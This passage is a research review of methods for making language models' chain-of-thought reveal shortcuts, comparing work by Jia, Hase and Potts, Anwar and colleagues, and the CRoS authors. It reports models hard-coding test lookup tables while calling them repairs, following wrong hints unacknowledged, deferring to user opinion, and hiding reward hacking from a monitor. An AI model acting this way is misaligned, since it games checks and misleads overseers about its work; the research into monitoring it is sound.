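FlashAttention is software that saves memory by never storing the full table of attention scores. The two masks have to alter that table, so using them on long texts takes a lot of memory.

### More visible shortcuts, and sometimes fewer

Jia and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary GRPO in three experiments. The trained models wrote their responses with ordinary attention, so any change in behaviour came from their weights. This is stronger evidence than CASE's scores, which depend heavily on a mask that stays on during the test.

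| Experiment | Model | Did the model use the shortcut less? | Did the reasoning show it more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted arithmetic | Gemma 3 1B | Partly, with CoT Gradient | Yes, with all four methods |
| Code repair | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | No | Yes, except with the gradient mask |
| DAPO-Math | Qwen2.5-7B | No | Yes, with CoT Gradient, the only method tested |

**Hinted arithmetic.** The model was given multiplication and division problems with a hint, a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. A model can therefore get about 75% of the answers right by always copying the hint. Accuracy levelled off near that figure under ordinary training and most of the modified methods. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, and its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number.

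All four methods made that number appear much more often. CoT Gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy when the hint was wrong, so it reduced the model's reliance on the hint as well as revealing it.

The mention rate counts any reasoning text that contains the hinted value, so it can overstate how often the reasoning refers to the hint. When the hint is right, a correct calculation will usually contain that value whether or not the model used the hint. When the model follows a wrong hint, stating the answer in the reasoning also counts as a mention.

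A better test altered the hinted number either in the question or in the reasoning and measured how far each change shifted the answer. Jia and colleagues combined the two shifts into one score:

(shift from reasoning − shift from question) / (shift from reasoning + shift from question)

Shifts of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative as the model relied more and more on the hint in the question. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero, while FACT's improvement was less consistent. A score near zero means both changes had about the same effect, so some of these models still relied only partly on their reasoning.

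In the code repair task, the model received a faulty program and some tests, and earned its reward by passing them. It could repair the program or cheat with a lookup table that pairs each test input with its expected output. With every method, the 4B model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Lookup tables became more common as training went on.

The reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask. It revealed the table much more often with the other three methods, and most consistently with CoT Gradient. A language model judge confirmed this, and the 12B model showed the same pattern.

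One published example shows how limited this openness can be. The prompt prohibited hard-coding the test inputs, but the ordinary model and the three models trained with CoT Gradient, FACT or the update mask all hard-coded them. The ordinary model discussed only edge cases in its reasoning. The other three wrote out a hard-coded lookup table in theirs, but presented it as a corrected version of the program. A monitor could spot the cheating in that reasoning, though it could also have found the same table in the final code.

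In the DAPO-Math experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems with no hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training had about the same accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often.

With ordinary training, the model became less likely over time to acknowledge a hint when it followed one. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgements held steady and implicit ones levelled off at around 90%. If "implicit" again means that the hinted value appears somewhere in the reasoning, the explicit rate is the better evidence. The model had never trained on hints, so it can't have learned to mention them because they were common in its training data.

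Jia and colleagues did not use the masks here because of the computing resources they require. Text length seems to be a bigger obstacle than model size, since the update mask did run on the 12B model in code repair. A question and response could total up to 2,816 tokens in code repair and 11,024 in DAPO-Math, and the longer maximum requires about 15 times as many attention scores. Nobody has shown that any of the four methods works on a model with more than 12 billion parameters, or on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

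### Changing the reward instead

Other researchers reward the reasoning itself without changing the update. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, does this on much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters. The model answers a question with and without a cue, such as the user's own opinion. A second model reads the reasoning produced with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the cue's influence. Training then favours the rewritten reasoning over the original.

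On a set of logic questions, a monitor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B argues that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong. It then writes that it will adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and answers that the act was acceptable. The training makes the model disclose its deference but is not designed to reduce it.

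It doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning, either. A model could take the user's opinion directly from the question and accurately write that it had done so. That statement would help a monitor, even though the direct path from question to answer remained open. The training also helped little with cues against an option. For these, the monitor's combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

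Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a closer link between reasoning and answer. Their method takes the 16 reasoning texts that the model wrote for the same question and calculates

ln p(A | Q, C) − ln [average of p(A | Q, Cₖ) over all 16 texts]

where C is the text that came with the answer A and Cₖ is each of the 16 in turn. To take an example with four texts, suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3 and the score is ln 3, or 1.10. A model that completely bypasses its reasoning scores zero, since every text gives the same probability. But a model that relies on its reasoning also scores zero if all 16 texts lead equally firmly to the same answer.

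One test used hard maths problems with a flawed checker that accepted any negative number. When rewarded only for passing the checker, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write reasonable-looking mathematics and then give a negative answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor made the concealment worse. When Anwar and colleagues added their own reward to these two, the cheating never developed. With their reward, cheating also disappeared during training on a programming task and became less common on a task of translating mathematics into formal code.

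These changes in behaviour are larger than those Jia and colleagues achieved in code repair, probably partly because of the monitor. The main experiments always combined the new reward with a penalty for reasoning that looked like cheating. Once a model's reasoning had to reveal its cheating, the penalty could discourage the cheating. Jia and colleagues used no such penalty, so their models could cheat openly without losing any reward.

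Rewards of this kind can also go wrong. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B with several rewards for reasoning that affects the answer. One of them rewarded answers that changed when the reasoning was cut short. With that reward, the model wrote about 350 tokens instead of 1,890 and acknowledged hints in only 4.8% of the cases where they had changed its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had better results with a similar reward on other tasks, so the outcome may depend on details such as the task and the exact reward.

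CRoS rewards correct responses whose answer becomes less likely when the reasoning steps are shuffled. It raised the acknowledgement rate from 20.2% to 34.0%, while ordinary training lowered it to 18.8%. However, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the answer probabilities, so the reward does not directly measure how much the model in training uses its own text.

The model also became more likely to follow hints. Its sycophancy score, averaged over the four types of hint, rose from 0.106 to 0.218. If that score is the share of questions on which the model followed a hint, then the share on which it followed one without acknowledging it rose from about 8% to 14%, even though it acknowledged a larger proportion of the hints it followed.
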